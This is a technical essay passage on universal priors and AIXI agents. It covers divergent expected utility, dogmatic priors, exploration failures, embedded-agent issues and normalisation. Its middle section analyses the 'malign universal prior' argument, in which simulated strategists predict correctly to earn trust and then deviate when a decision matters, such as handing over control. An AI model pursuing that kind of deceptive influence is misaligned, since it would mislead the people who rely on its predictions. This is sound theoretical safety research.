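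If a program can calculate L_n, and L_n has no upper limit, an agent using M would keep buying insurance for ever, however slowly L_n grows. Let nᵢ be the first n at which L_n reaches 4^i. As in the argument about the slow tail, a program can find nᵢ from i, so the break probability after nᵢ ones is at least a fixed multiple of 1/i². The expected loss there is at least the same multiple of 4^i/i², which grows without limit. The agent would keep buying insurance even if L_n were only the number of times one has to apply log₂ to n to get down to 1.

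If the premium rises in proportion to the stakes, the ratio c/L stays the same and the number of payments stays finite, but the later payments become expensive. With L_n = n and a premium of 0.0005 · n, the agent with the toy prior still pays 58 times, but its total cost is now 2.15 million, half of it from the last payment.

### Utilities without a bound

When the stakes grow over time, an agent that must decide once whether to accept a contract covering all future losses faces an infinite expected loss. The toy prior shows this with L_n = log₂ n. If we group the powers of two by exponent (16 to 31, 32 to 63 and so on), each group adds about 0.19 to the expected loss, and there are infinitely many groups. If two such contracts both have infinite expected losses, the agent cannot use those losses to compare them.

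Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved a general theorem of this kind. In his model the environment is an unknown function from natural numbers to natural numbers. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and wants the expected utility of a new input k. He makes three assumptions:

- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that agrees with the data so far.
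- The probability of each of these functions is at least some positive number that a program can calculate from the function's position in a list of all programs.
- The absolute value of the utility is at least as large as some computable function that has no upper limit.

Under these assumptions, the series that defines the expected utility does not converge for any untried input. The proof constructs hypotheses whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink. Let B(x) be the largest number that any of the first x programs prints when given k, ignoring programs that never finish. B exceeds each computable function infinitely often. De Blanc turns each program that finishes into a hypothesis that reproduces all the data so far and, for any new input, gives an output whose utility is at least as large in absolute value as the number the program printed. A computable function gives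 a positive lower bound on the probability of each hypothesis, and B exceeds the reciprocal of that bound infinitely often. So for infinitely many hypotheses, probability times utility has an absolute value of at least 1, which means the series cannot converge.

More data would not help, because the construction copies whatever data there are. The utility does not have to grow quickly, because the hypothesis can search outputs of any size for one with enough utility.

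*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and whose utility depends on its whole infinite sequence of percepts. De Blanc calls a utility function computably unbounded from above if a program that sees only the beginning of a sequence can sometimes prove a lower bound on the utility of the whole sequence, and these bounds can be arbitrarily high. The expected utility of every policy is then either plus infinity or undefined. If the utility function is also computably unbounded from below, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

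He considers four possible ways to avoid the problem. The simplest is a bounded utility, for which the expected value always exists. The second and third are to consider fewer environments or to let utility depend on something other than percepts. The theorem then no longer applies, but the expected utility may still not exist. The fourth is a utility that no program can calculate. His example is the Kolmogorov complexity of the percepts, which he says has a finite expected value under any policy. That is true if the i-th program in a list has weight 2^(−i), as in his sample prior. It is false with weights of 2^(−K), because the sum of K(n) · 2^(−K(n)) over all n is at least a fixed multiple of the sum of 1/(n · log₂ n), which is infinite.

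A bounded utility guarantees that every policy has a value, but there may still be no best policy. Suppose an agent receives 1 − 1/t for pressing a button for the first time at step t, and nothing if it never presses it. Pressing one step later always earns more, so no policy is best, and an agent that always waits gets nothing. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which generalises AIXI to arbitrary utilities, contains a similar example and therefore requires utilities to be continuous, which here means that histories that agree for long enough must have nearly equal utilities. The button violates this because a history in which the agent presses it very late agrees for a long time with one in which it never does, but the first has a utility near 1 and the second has a utility of 0.

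### Longer plans

In the original insurance problem, looking further ahead doesn't change the agent's choice. Each premium covers only the next step, so the agent can leave later decisions until it reaches them. The horizon matters when an action has lasting effects.

Suppose the agent receives a one-time offer of permanent cover for a single payment of 0.01, with L = 1. The agent compares the price with the probability that the run will ever break. Under the toy prior, permanent cover is still worth buying after 2^108 ones (about 3·10^32), although after 128 ones the same agent stops paying 0.01 to cover a single step. Under the variant of Laplace's rule, permanent cover is worth buying only for the first 97 steps. With M, the probability of a later break shrinks more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero, so no computable function of the price gives a step after which the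 agent would refuse the offer.

Between these extremes are plans about as long as the run so far. The chance that the run breaks before its length doubles follows from a lemma of Hutter's. If a simple program assigns a number k to each n, then the sum of 2^(−K(n)) over all n with the same k is 2^(−K(k)), up to a constant factor. Let k be log₂ n rounded down. The probability of a break while the run grows from 2^k to 2^(k+1) is then 2^(−K(k)), up to a constant factor. For most k this lies between about 1/(k · (log₂ k)²) and 1/k. So although the risk over one step typically falls at least as fast as 1/n, the risk over such a plan typically falls only roughly as 1/log₂ n.

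In the toy prior, the chance of a break between 2^20 ones and the last step before 2^21 is 1 in 540. The first step alone accounts for half of this chance. An agent that can prepare quickly needs to do so only at the peaks. If preparation takes a million steps, the agent has to begin long before the peak and bear the burden throughout. Discounting later losses reduces the effect. With a discount of 0.1% per step, for example, breaks more than 10,000 steps away hardly count.

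### Hypotheses that contain strategists

The breaks discussed so far are more probable at simple moments because those moments take few bits to specify. Paul Christiano suggested another reason why the prior might favour particular moments. Some programs might simulate whole worlds with intelligent inhabitants, who could choose when their program's predictions go wrong. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), a sceptical forum post, traces the argument to his 2016 blog post. Xu (2020) states it most fully in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

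Xu imagines someone who uses the universal prior to predict what a person will type next. One program that fits the data simulates our universe from its beginning and picks out the typing. Another simulates a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours and output what the person types. The universal prior does not penalise long running times, so the second program may have as much weight as the first if the other universe has simple laws. The inhabitants of that universe might realise that their behaviour influences predictions elsewhere. They could then predict correctly long enough to be believed, and deviate when someone uses the prior to make a decision that matters to them, the inhabitants.

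Xu argues that the program containing the strategists has no instruction to deviate. It describes only the laws and starting state of their universe and where to read off the output, and the inhabitants work out when to deviate. This is a reply to the objection that a program which predicts correctly and then deviates must be longer than one which always predicts correctly. The objection holds for the breaking programs in the section on runs, because they contain a description of n.

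By Xu's rough figures, strategists can ignore every universe except those where someone uses a version of the prior that favours them, perhaps one in a million to one in a billion. They can also ignore unimportant decisions, which may be 999 out of 1,000. If they put all their weight on the remaining cases, they gain a factor of 10^9 to 10^12, or 30 to 40 bits. Xu estimates that specifying a universe with such inhabitants takes 10 to 1,000 bytes, or 80 to 8,000 bits. That is more than the strategists gain, so the argument depends on how many bits the honest program needs to specify its own universe and find the data in it.

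The bits needed to specify where the data come from led Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, to take the argument more seriously. The universal prior doesn't assume that its data come from an agent's sensors rather than from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so the honest program needs bits to specify the right planet and the right device. Strategists care only about places where someone makes decisions, which narrows down the location without extra bits in their program. Wyeth thinks the bits this saves may roughly offset those needed to specify the laws of the strategists' universe, but does not claim to know.

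### Whether the strategists could succeed

Strategists inside a program must also get their predictions into its output. *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* argues that they cannot know how. For example, their universe might run on a machine with 80 instructions, each of which writes a 0, writes a 1 or writes nothing. That gives 3^80 (about 10^38) combinations, which could all look equally likely to the strategists. Since they never learn whether an attempt has worked, their guesses can be no better than chance, and reasonable agents might prefer to use their resources for something else.

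Christiano replied that people trying to be read don't have to guess a single output rule. They could ignore rules that nobody can control and act on many others at once, for instance by arranging matter in enormous patterns or producing particle collisions of unprecedented energy. The honest program also needs an unusual output rule, because hardly any rule reads the pixels of one particular camera. He thinks the comparison strongly favours the people trying to be read. His reply answers the objection that their guesses are no better than chance, since even random guesses can cover more rules than one camera does. But it doesn't show how many rules anyone could control, and neither side calculated this for an actual machine.

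*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different difficulty. The strategists need to understand what users of the prior will predict, but they have less computing power than using the prior requires. According to a reply to the post, such gaps in computing power are common because algorithms that solve the same problem differ enormously in efficiency. The strategists could therefore plausibly have partial knowledge of the predictions, though no program, including one that contains strategists, can calculate M exactly.

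Wyeth lists further requirements. The other universe must be simple and must evolve intelligent life, probably quite early, since a very late moment can take many bits to specify. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about other universes and have the resources to simulate them. They may also have to coordinate with strategists elsewhere who have different goals. Xu discusses the objection that their efforts might otherwise cancel out, and answers that one simple universe may have most of the influence over a given decision, or that 100 equally influential universes could each act with a probability of 1%.

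### Whether important moments run out

Wyeth also applies the counting argument about simple numbers to the strategists. A complete hypothesis must specify when they intervene, and moments simple enough to have substantial probability become rarer over time. Someone who keeps observing no intervention should eventually conclude that they are not in such a simulation.

This follows from the bounds on M's errors, which hold whatever its programs contain. But the upper bound on the probability of a wrong symbol, already weak for a 100-bit program, is far weaker here. If a program for observations of a real world has a million bits, the bound rules nothing out until K(n) exceeds two million. Wyeth himself says the point does not refute the argument. Complexity grows very slowly, so the possibility of intervention could influence decisions for many years.

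The toy prior shows how slowly the strategists might lose weight. Suppose they start with a combined weight 1,024 times that of the honest hypothesis and divide it among moments of deviation as the toy prior does. After 2^20 correct predictions, they still have 98% of the total weight. The probability of a deviation is 1/56 at the next step and about 1.7·10^(−8) at the step after that. They keep more than half the total weight until the number of observations approaches 2^1024, or about 10^308. Even so, the total error over the whole sequence is at most ln 1,025, or about 6.9.

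Wei Dai, whose comment on an earlier post Wyeth quotes, argues that the strategists need not lose any weight. After each intervention they could stop the simulation and use its resources for a new one, starting from a copy in which nothing has gone wrong. But M already includes every simulation a program will ever run. Each one needs a description of its place in the program's output, and by Kraft's inequality the weights of these descriptions have a finite sum. Each intervention that fails to occur removes part of that sum. The combined weight of simulations with an intervention still to come must therefore tend to zero, although new simulations can delay this beyond any computable bound.

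In the comments on Wyeth's post, one commenter uses the error bound to argue that even a version of the prior restricted to programs of limited length and running time would behave sensibly. Another replies that strategists would predict very well on average, stay far below the bound, and save their few wrong predictions for the moments that matter. The limit on costly mistakes supports the second commenter, because it permits a total excess loss of a million times L if the observations have a million-bit program. One loss of that size may be all the strategists need, for example if the decision is whether to hand over control for good.

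### Whether another prior or decision rule would help

Xu suggests that a penalty on running time might reduce the strategists' weight, because they have to evolve, discover their laws of physics and simulate other universes before they can predict anything. But an honest program that simulates our universe from its beginning is also extremely slow, so the penalty would reduce its weight too. The penalty would favour faster programs that predict without simulating everything, and one participant in the discussion of Wyeth's post doubts we could know that such programs have no goals of their own. Xu also considers using a precise historical detail to choose the reference machine, so that strategists would need a very exact simulation to find out which version of the prior to influence.

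In a review of Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy argues that the problem extends beyond the universal prior and threatens any agent that prefers simple explanations, has hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations, and can reason well enough to estimate what kinds of simulators exist. A speed prior meets the first two conditions, so she does not expect it to help much. She thinks a robust defence probably has to replace hypotheses that refer directly to the agent's observations with hypotheses that describe a world containing the agent. As she says, her argument is informal, and it relies on a story rather than a proof.

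Some commenters blame the agent's decision rule rather than its prior. They argue that if an agent would never do what simulators want, the simulators have no reason to simulate it, so it can disregard the possibility that it is in a simulation. One reply is that an agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can apply any decision rule. A strategic hypothesis would look to the agent like a prediction that certain actions will turn out badly, not like an attack. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice, though he finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument that it is.

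## Errors about actions the agent does not take

A hypothesis can predict that an action will turn out badly even if it contains no strategists. If the agent believes the hypothesis and avoids the action, it will never find out whether the prediction was right. A forecaster does not have this problem, because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. On-policy learning means learning what follows from the actions one takes, while off-policy learning means learning what would follow from other actions.

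### What the error bound covers

The total error bound holds whatever actions AIXI takes, but it covers only the percepts that follow those actions. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value, but its estimates for other actions generally need not.

An example with two levers shows how large the second kind of error can be. Lever A always gives a reward of 0.5, and lever B would always give 1. Only two hypotheses remain, the correct one and a trap in which A gives 0.5 until the agent first pulls B, and every reward from then on is zero. Let w be the weight of the trap. With m cycles left, always pulling A gives a total of m/2 and switching to B gives (1 − w) · m on average, so the agent tries B only if w is below 1/2. Waiting a while before trying B gives an average total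 between these two, so it never does better than both.

The number of cycles cancels out. In the earlier lever example, a failed attempt lost the agent one cycle, so it would try B whenever the favourable hypothesis had a weight above 1/(m + 1). With a million cycles left, one chance in a million was enough. A longer future does not make the agent more willing to risk a permanent trap, because it would lose that longer future too.

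If the trap's program is one bit shorter than the correct one, w is 2/3 and the agent pulls A forever. Both hypotheses predict with certainty that A will pay 0.5, so each payment leaves their weights unchanged. After a million pulls, w is still 2/3. The agent has made no prediction errors, but it has collected 500,000 less than it could have.

The threshold depends on the reward the agent already receives. If A gives reward r, the agent stays with A as long as the trap's weight w exceeds 1 − r. For r = 0.01, w must exceed 0.99.

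### Dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter showed that a universal prior can set such a trap around any computable policy π. They start from an ordinary universal prior ξ and define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π. At the first deviation, ν gives zero reward and continues to do so for ever. The new prior is

½ ν + (ε/2) ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. It is still universal, because it gives every environment at least ε/2 times its old weight. Leike and Hutter call it dogmatic.

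ν and ξ give the same probability to everything the agent observes while it follows π, so their weights stay in the ratio 1 : ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, deviating earns nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. If the agent expects π to earn more than ε on average, the action that π prescribes is therefore the only optimal one. For ε = 0.01, the agent abandons π only if it expects π to earn 1% of the maximum or less.

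One example is a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly. It earns an average of 1/3, and an AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior does no better, although random guessing would earn 1/2. Similarly, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any slot machine that pays something on average, or in any loop of states with some reward. However, an agent that cares only about the next reward does succeed at sequence prediction, because it loses nothing by departing from the policy when the policy's guess is about to earn nothing. The Bayesian agent also learns to act optimally if it can always get from any state to any other and its planning horizon grows without limit.

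The dogmatic prior differs surprisingly little from the ordinary one. Leike and Hutter calculate that the dogmatic reference machine can run the ordinary machine's programs with about −log₂ ε extra bits, which is about seven bits for ε = 0.01. Switching to that machine would add only about five to the bound on a forecaster's total error, but an agent that switched could lose almost all of its reward.

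The ordinary machine, in turn, needs a description of the dogmatic one, which includes π. A complicated dogma is therefore improbable on an ordinary machine, but "always pull A" has a very short description. Symmetry may protect an agent from such a simple dogma. A program that rewards the first deviation with 1 for ever is about as long as one that punishes it with 0 for ever. If the two have equal weight and nothing else matters, deviating is worth 0.5, and the agent deviates from any policy that earns less. No theorem ensures this balance, and a machine on which "punish" takes seven bits less than "reward" would not have it.

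An agent can refute ν only by disobeying, because ν copies the predictions of ξ for as long as the agent obeys. Readers of the theorem have objected that an agent would soon find out that it is not in such a hell. This is true if the trap hypothesis predicts the results of obedience worse than its rivals do. Suppose it also states that A gives a reward of 0.01, while A really gives 0.5. The first pull of A then contradicts the hypothesis, and the agent is free to try B.

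An operator could temporarily override the agent's choices and force it to take an action it avoids. In the lever example, one forced pull of B would be enough. But a prior can wrongly predict punishment or reward for any action, including some so destructive that nobody would want to test them.

### Indifferent priors, and two measures of optimality

Leike and Hutter's other bad prior makes every policy optimal for an agent that cares about only m steps. When there are two possible actions, the new reference machine first reads m random bits. If the bit for step t is 1, it swaps the two actions at that step before passing the agent's choice to an ordinary machine. Each swap has probability 1/2, so both actions lead to the same distribution of percepts. Learning which action was rewarded at one step does not help at the next, because each step has its own bit. The agent's behaviour therefore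 depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

This machine is much stranger than the dogmatic one. It has no programs of m bits or fewer, and it has to be designed for a particular lifetime, so the theorem would no longer apply if the same agent lived longer. Leike and Hutter regard both machines as unnatural, but they have no general test for naturalness, and Müller's search for a machine-independent probability did not produce such a test.

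These results undermine two claims that AIXI is optimal. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property, even one that never does anything. Suppose a rival did at least as well as some policy π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must choose differently after some history. Consider an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent acts as π would and 0 forever otherwise. The policy π does better than its rival in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. A program for this environment needs only the finite history and one action, so it exists even if no program can compute π.

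The other claim concerns Legg–Hutter intelligence. This measure, proposed by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is a policy's average reward over all environments ν, weighted by the universal prior:

Υ(π) = Σ_ν w_ν · V_ν(π),

where V_ν(π) is the policy's expected discounted reward in ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. With a different prior, this breaks down in both directions:

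- An AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior scores as close as one likes to the minimum on any given version of the measure.
- For any AIXI, one can choose the measure so that AIXI scores at most ε and the best policy at least 1 − ε. Nearly all the weight goes to an environment that punishes AIXI's first action for ever and rewards any other first action for ever.
- Any computable policy, including doing nothing, comes within ε of the maximum on some version of the measure.

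For a forecaster, changing the reference machine adds a constant to the bound on total error. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI's reward has no similar guarantee, and they conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Their theorems do not show that AIXI fails on any particular machine that was not chosen to make it fail.

### Orseau's results on stopping too early

Even an agent with a well-chosen prior can act suboptimally. In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010), Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI is sometimes suboptimal, and extended the result to agents with an infinite horizon and to any fixed prior. Lattimore and Hutter explain in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) that the central idea is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

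A variant of the lever example shows why. Lever A always gives a reward of 0.5. Lever B gives 0 at first, but at some unknown step it may switch permanently to 1. Half the prior weight is on B never switching, and the other half is spread in any way over the possible switching steps. Each reward counts 1% less than the one before, so the whole future counts as much as 100 undiscounted steps.

If the agent tries B and it does not pay, it loses 0.5. If B has started to pay, the agent gains 0.5 at this and every later step, which is worth 50. It therefore tries B only if the probability q that B has started to pay satisfies 50q > 0.5(1 − q), or q > 1/101. (Planning further trials does not change this condition, since the agent can make them whether or not it tries B now.)

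Each failed trial removes more than 1/101 of the remaining weight and so raises the weight of "B never pays" by a factor of at least 1.01. That weight starts at 1/2 and cannot exceed 1, and 1.01^70 is greater than 2, so the agent makes at most 69 failed trials. If B starts to pay after the last one, the agent never notices and loses half a reward per step for ever. A more patient agent, for which the future is worth 10,000 steps, makes at most 6,931 failed trials.

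No threat of punishment is involved here, and the agent is behaving rationally by its own prior, since a late start really is improbable according to that prior. The failure appears only if one asks the agent to do well in every environment in the class. Lattimore and Hutter distinguish two versions of that demand:

- A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment, the difference between its value and the best possible value from the same point tends to zero.
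- It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this difference over time tends to zero. The agent may then go on making bad mistakes for ever, as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time.

Hutter conjectured that AIXI meets the weak version in the class of all computable environments. Orseau refuted this, and the result applies to every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior.

Lattimore and Hutter extend the negative results to all agents with deterministic policies, proving that none is strongly optimal if the discounting is computable. In their proof, action A gives a reward of 0.5 and action B gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop taking B many times in a row, because each long run of B would noticeably lower its value. They then construct a second environment in which a long enough run of B unlocks a reward of 1 for ever. With a 1% discount per step, a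 run of about 29 is enough. The policy never completes this run, so its value stays at or below 0.5, although 0.75 is available.

The weak version is possible in deterministic environments with a constant discount rate, but no computable policy achieves it, by an argument similar to Legg's about predictors. A program that can compute the policy can also give a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy chooses.

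If the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), an agent of age t has a planning horizon proportional to t. To find out whether B is better over such a horizon, it has to explore repeatedly, each time for a fixed fraction of its life. This exploration alone keeps its average loss from vanishing, even if its policy is uncomputable.

### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI treats its actions as inputs from outside, so its hypotheses do not have to explain them. A real agent, however, is part of the world it predicts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the most direct way to include actions in the agent's predictions. Their joint AIXI applies the universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so each hypothesis predicts both. When the agent considers an action, it reweights every hypothesis by the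 probability that hypothesis assigned to the action, and so treats the action as evidence about the world before taking it.

Suppose joint AIXI has pulled A 100 times and now considers B. The program "A for ever" has predicted the actions perfectly, but it gives B no probability, so it drops out. The agent has to judge the consequences of B by the remaining programs, which are the ones that contribute to the break probability.

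One program might describe both levers correctly and treat the actions as coin flips, which gives 100 pulls of A followed by one of B a probability of 2^(−101). Another might print 100 pulls of A with their rewards, then a pull of B, then zero reward for ever. Apart from its fixed instructions, this second program needs only the number 100, which takes 12 bits in the code behind the toy prior. If the two programs are otherwise equally long, the agent considers zero reward for ever after pulling B to be 2^89 times as probable as the correct payment.

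The universal prior also contains less extreme alternatives. A program can print 100 pulls of A and then one of B while describing the levers correctly. It needs the same 12 bits to encode the number, so its weight relative to the disaster program depends only on which program's fixed instructions are shorter, and thus on the reference machine.

The length of the run affects all these breaking programs equally. Each already contains the date of the deviation, so it can use the same date for a change in the rewards with only a few more bits. For ordinary AIXI, a hypothesis that the levers change at a particular step must include all the bits needed to specify that date. For joint AIXI, the hypothesis that something else changes when it deviates takes only a few extra bits at any point in the run, so the agent may keep to its habit.

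Wyeth and Hutter prove a different failure in an environment where the reward copies the agent's action, 0 or 1. For some sequence of actions, the product of the probabilities that the joint prior gives to the correct rewards tends to zero. Under AIXI's prior, this product stays above a positive constant for every sequence of actions. So the joint prior does not dominate AIXI's prior, and the joint prior's total logarithmic loss can be infinite in one of the simplest possible environments.

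No program can compute such a sequence of actions, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose one. Wyeth and Hutter allow for the worst case because AIXI's policy is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so no hypothesis describes it exactly. They also show that with the normalised prior, the probability of the correct percept tends to 1 in every computable deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. Nobody knows whether this extends to random environments. The result covers only percepts that follow actions the agent takes, so the agent can still hold a false belief that keeps it from deviating.

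Self-AIXI, another design, from 2023, is uncertain of its own policy but treats the policy and the environment as independent. Its actions therefore give it no evidence about the environment, and its prior over environments equals AIXI's up to a constant factor. Reflective AIXI gives its hypotheses access to a special oracle, which lets them describe agents as powerful as itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, mainly because a program can approximate such an oracle in the limit. Reflective AIXI therefore has a randomised algorithm that gives a provisional answer whenever it is stopped and converges as it runs longer. Its actions also no longer fall outside its own hypotheses, though the model still assumes unlimited computing power.

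### Making the agent explore

Most proposed remedies add exploration that the prior would not justify. Thompson sampling does this by having the agent draw one hypothesis at random according to the current weights, act as if it were true for one planning horizon, and then draw again.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that the expected difference between this agent's value and the best possible value tends to zero in any countable class that contains the true environment. The proof derives off-policy knowledge from on-policy learning. After enough time, the hypotheses that still have substantial weight agree with the true environment about the results of the agent's behaviour. The agent has a fixed positive probability of following the best policy for each of these hypotheses. The hypotheses must therefore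 agree about the results of each other's best policies, so the reward that a sampled hypothesis predicts is close to what the agent will get.

In the lever example with a trap weight of 0.99, the agent draws the correct hypothesis in one stretch out of 100. With a 1% discount, a horizon that covers 99% of the future lasts 459 steps. The agent would therefore first pull B after about 45,000 steps on average. A real agent would take somewhat longer, because the theorem requires the stretches to cover more and more of the future.

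The guarantee has no rate of convergence, and a prior can make it nearly useless for any practical period. The universal mixture ξ belongs to the class of environments behind AIXI, so a prior can give it a weight close to 1. Thompson sampling then acts like AIXI almost all the time. Thompson sampling also falls short of strong optimality. Leike and colleagues describe a class of environments in which the agent must keep checking forever whether a path has opened. Each check takes two steps, and after the first the agent is committed to a second that will probably be wasted.

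Exploration can also lose more reward than it gains. Another of their examples has n possible slot machines, each with n + 1 arms. The first arm always pays 1 − ε, and one of the others pays 1. If ε is small enough, the Bayesian agent takes the first arm and loses ε per step. Thompson sampling tries about n/2 arms before it finds the best one. For n = 100 and ε = 0.001, the Bayesian agent loses 0.1 over 100 steps, and Thompson sampling loses about 50.

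Other agents explore more deliberately:

- **BayesExp** acts like AIXI until the information it expects to gain from exploring exceeds a threshold. It then seeks information for one planning horizon. The threshold falls towards zero over time. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.
- **Optimistic agents** act on the most favourable hypothesis that the data have not yet excluded. Leike and colleagues list optimism among the ways to achieve asymptotic optimality. The set of hypotheses has to be restricted, because among all programs there is always one that promises paradise for the next untried action.
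- **Knowledge-seeking agents**, which Orseau introduced, ignore rewards and maximise what they learn. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), they eventually learn their environment perfectly.

An agent rewarded for learning can behave differently depending on how learning is measured. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compares three definitions. One rewards the agent for reducing its uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. The other two reward it for percepts to which it had given a low probability. These rewards have much the same effect in a deterministic environment, but an agent rewarded for improbable percepts will always be attracted to a fair coin. With a logarithmic reward, it earns one bit per toss, however well it knows the coin. An agent rewarded for reducing its uncertainty earns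 nothing once it knows that the coin is fair.

The table shows how all these agents handle the two levers when the trap weight is 0.99. Pulling B would reveal which hypothesis is true, giving an average of 0.08 bits of information.

| Agent | First pull of B | Reward per step afterwards, if the levers are safe | Reward per step afterwards, if the trap is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | never | 0.5 (stays with A) | 0.5 (stays with A) |
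| Thompson sampling | after about 45,000 steps | 1 | 0 |
| BayesExp | once the threshold is below the expected gain | 1 | 0 |
| Optimistic agent | at once | 1 | 0 |
| Knowledge-seeking agent | at once | 0.5 or 1 (indifferent) | 0 |

As the last column shows, every agent that is sure to discover a false threat is also sure to walk into a real one. If the weight of 0.99 reflected good evidence, AIXI would be right to stay with A. Leike and colleagues point out that any asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, in case it contains hidden treasure. Once caught, the agent is still asymptotically optimal, because all actions are then equally bad and therefore equally optimal.

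They also have a guarantee for undiscounted total reward. An asymptotically optimal agent's average loss per step, compared with the best informed policy, tends to zero if the agent can recover from its mistakes and its discounting is well behaved. The recovery condition excludes traps. It compares an agent that follows the best policy throughout with one that follows the worst policy until step t and then switches to the best, and it requires the gap between their values to tend to zero as t grows.

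Leike and colleagues left open whether any policy that makes random choices could be strongly asymptotically optimal. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents one, called Inq. Inq needs a bounded planning horizon and is not computable for the class of all computable environments. The paper points out that an agent can meet the standard without succeeding. An agent that destroys itself at the first step is asymptotically optimal because it receives zero reward whatever it does next.

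### Approximations in small worlds

Programmers can build these agents only with much smaller sets of hypotheses. In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, which replaces the universal prior with context tree weighting and plans by random sampling. Its model can also be wrong about actions the agent has not tried, though less drastically than a dogmatic prior.

In the smallest case, the only context is the last action and the reward is a single bit. Half the weight is on a tree that ignores the action, and half is on a tree that keeps separate counts for actions A and B. If the agent has taken only A, and was rewarded in 60% of the cycles, both trees predicted those rewards equally well and their weights are still equal. For B, the first tree predicts a 60% chance of reward and the second predicts 50%, since it has no counts for B. The average is 55%, and taking A more often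 will not bring it closer to the true rate for B. An agent that looked only one step ahead would stay with A even if B always gave a reward. An agent with a longer plan would try B, because a failure loses little reward and the tree with separate counts allows for B being much better.

Aslanides and colleagues implemented variants of AIXI in a common framework, which *AIXIjs* (2017) describes more fully. They write that earlier non-trivial experiments with AIXI had used only MC-AIXI-CTW, and that nobody had tested the variants. Their test world is a square grid. The agent sees only which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls. It loses 1 point for walking over an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. A dispenser gives 100 points with a fixed probability θ in each cycle, but looks like an empty tile. The best policy is to find the dispenser with the highest θ and stay there.

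The rules of this world are enough to make the agents behave differently. Suppose the agent knows there is one dispenser with θ = 0.75, but not where it is. One cycle without a reward makes a tile four times less probable as the dispenser's location, so a Bayesian agent does best to check other tiles. A Thompson sampling agent picks a tile, walks to it and stays until its stretch ends. With the 459-step horizon from before, one wrong guess can waste several hundred cycles, when each cycle at the dispenser would have earned 75 points on average. Aslanides and colleagues describe this commitment to a single hypothesis for a significant time as part of the method.

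They also include an agent that selects a hypothesis by two-part MDL, with the logarithmic loss multiplied by a factor λ, and then acts as if that hypothesis were certain. If the agent rejected only hypotheses that the data contradict, it could wait on an empty tile for ever, because a dispenser with θ = 0.75 can give no reward any number of times in a row. With λ = 1, each cycle without reward adds two bits to the total description length of the wrong hypothesis. If the wrong tile takes ten bits less to describe than the right one, the agent leaves after the sixth such cycle.

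## Probability that is missing from the prior

Many programs for the reference machine stop producing output. Some print x and halt, while others print x and then run for ever without printing another symbol. Both kinds contribute to M(x) but not to M(x0) or M(x1), and their share of M(x) is the missing probability after x. In the grid world, by contrast, an agent receives a percept in every cycle, even if it waits on an empty tile for ever without a reward.

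Take a machine with only three programs:

| Program | Output | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ones for ever | 1/2 |
| 10 | 11, then the machine halts | 1/4 |
| 11 | 110, then the machine runs for ever without printing | 1/4 |

All three programs begin by printing two ones, so M(11) = 1. M then gives another one a probability of 1/2 and a zero a probability of 1/4. The remaining 1/4 is missing because one program halts at that point. If the next bit is a one, only the first program still fits, and no probability is missing from then on. If it is a zero, only the looping program fits, and all the probability is missing at the next step.

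A prior must have such gaps if it dominates every computable distribution and a program can approximate it from below. Without missing probability, its values for all strings of a given length would add up to exactly 1. A program could raise its estimates for these strings until they added up to, say, 0.999, at which point none of them could be too low by more than 0.001. The prior would therefore be computable, which the opposing sequences described earlier rule out.

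### What normalising costs

The normalised prior divides the probability of each next symbol by the sum for both:

M_norm(a | x) = M(xa) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

The probability of a whole string is the product of these predictions. In the example, the normalised probability after two ones is 2/3 for another one and 1/3 for a zero. *The probability of "undefined" (non-converging) output in generating the universal probability distribution* (2008) describes an equivalent procedure. After random input has made the machine print x, the procedure adds more random bits until the machine prints another symbol, and compares how often that symbol is a zero with how often it is a one.

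Normalising can only raise the probability of a string. Here it raises the probability of 111 from M(111) = 1/2 to M_norm(111) = 2/3. The normalised prior therefore keeps M's dominance, and its errors on a computable sequence are never larger than M's.

However, normalisation makes the probabilities of strings harder to approximate. A program can approximate M(x) from below, but its estimates of M_norm(x) may move up and down before they converge. Functions that a program can approximate in this weaker sense are called limit computable. Normalisation doesn't make predictions harder to approximate, because M(a | x) is also limit computable and no program can approximate it from below.

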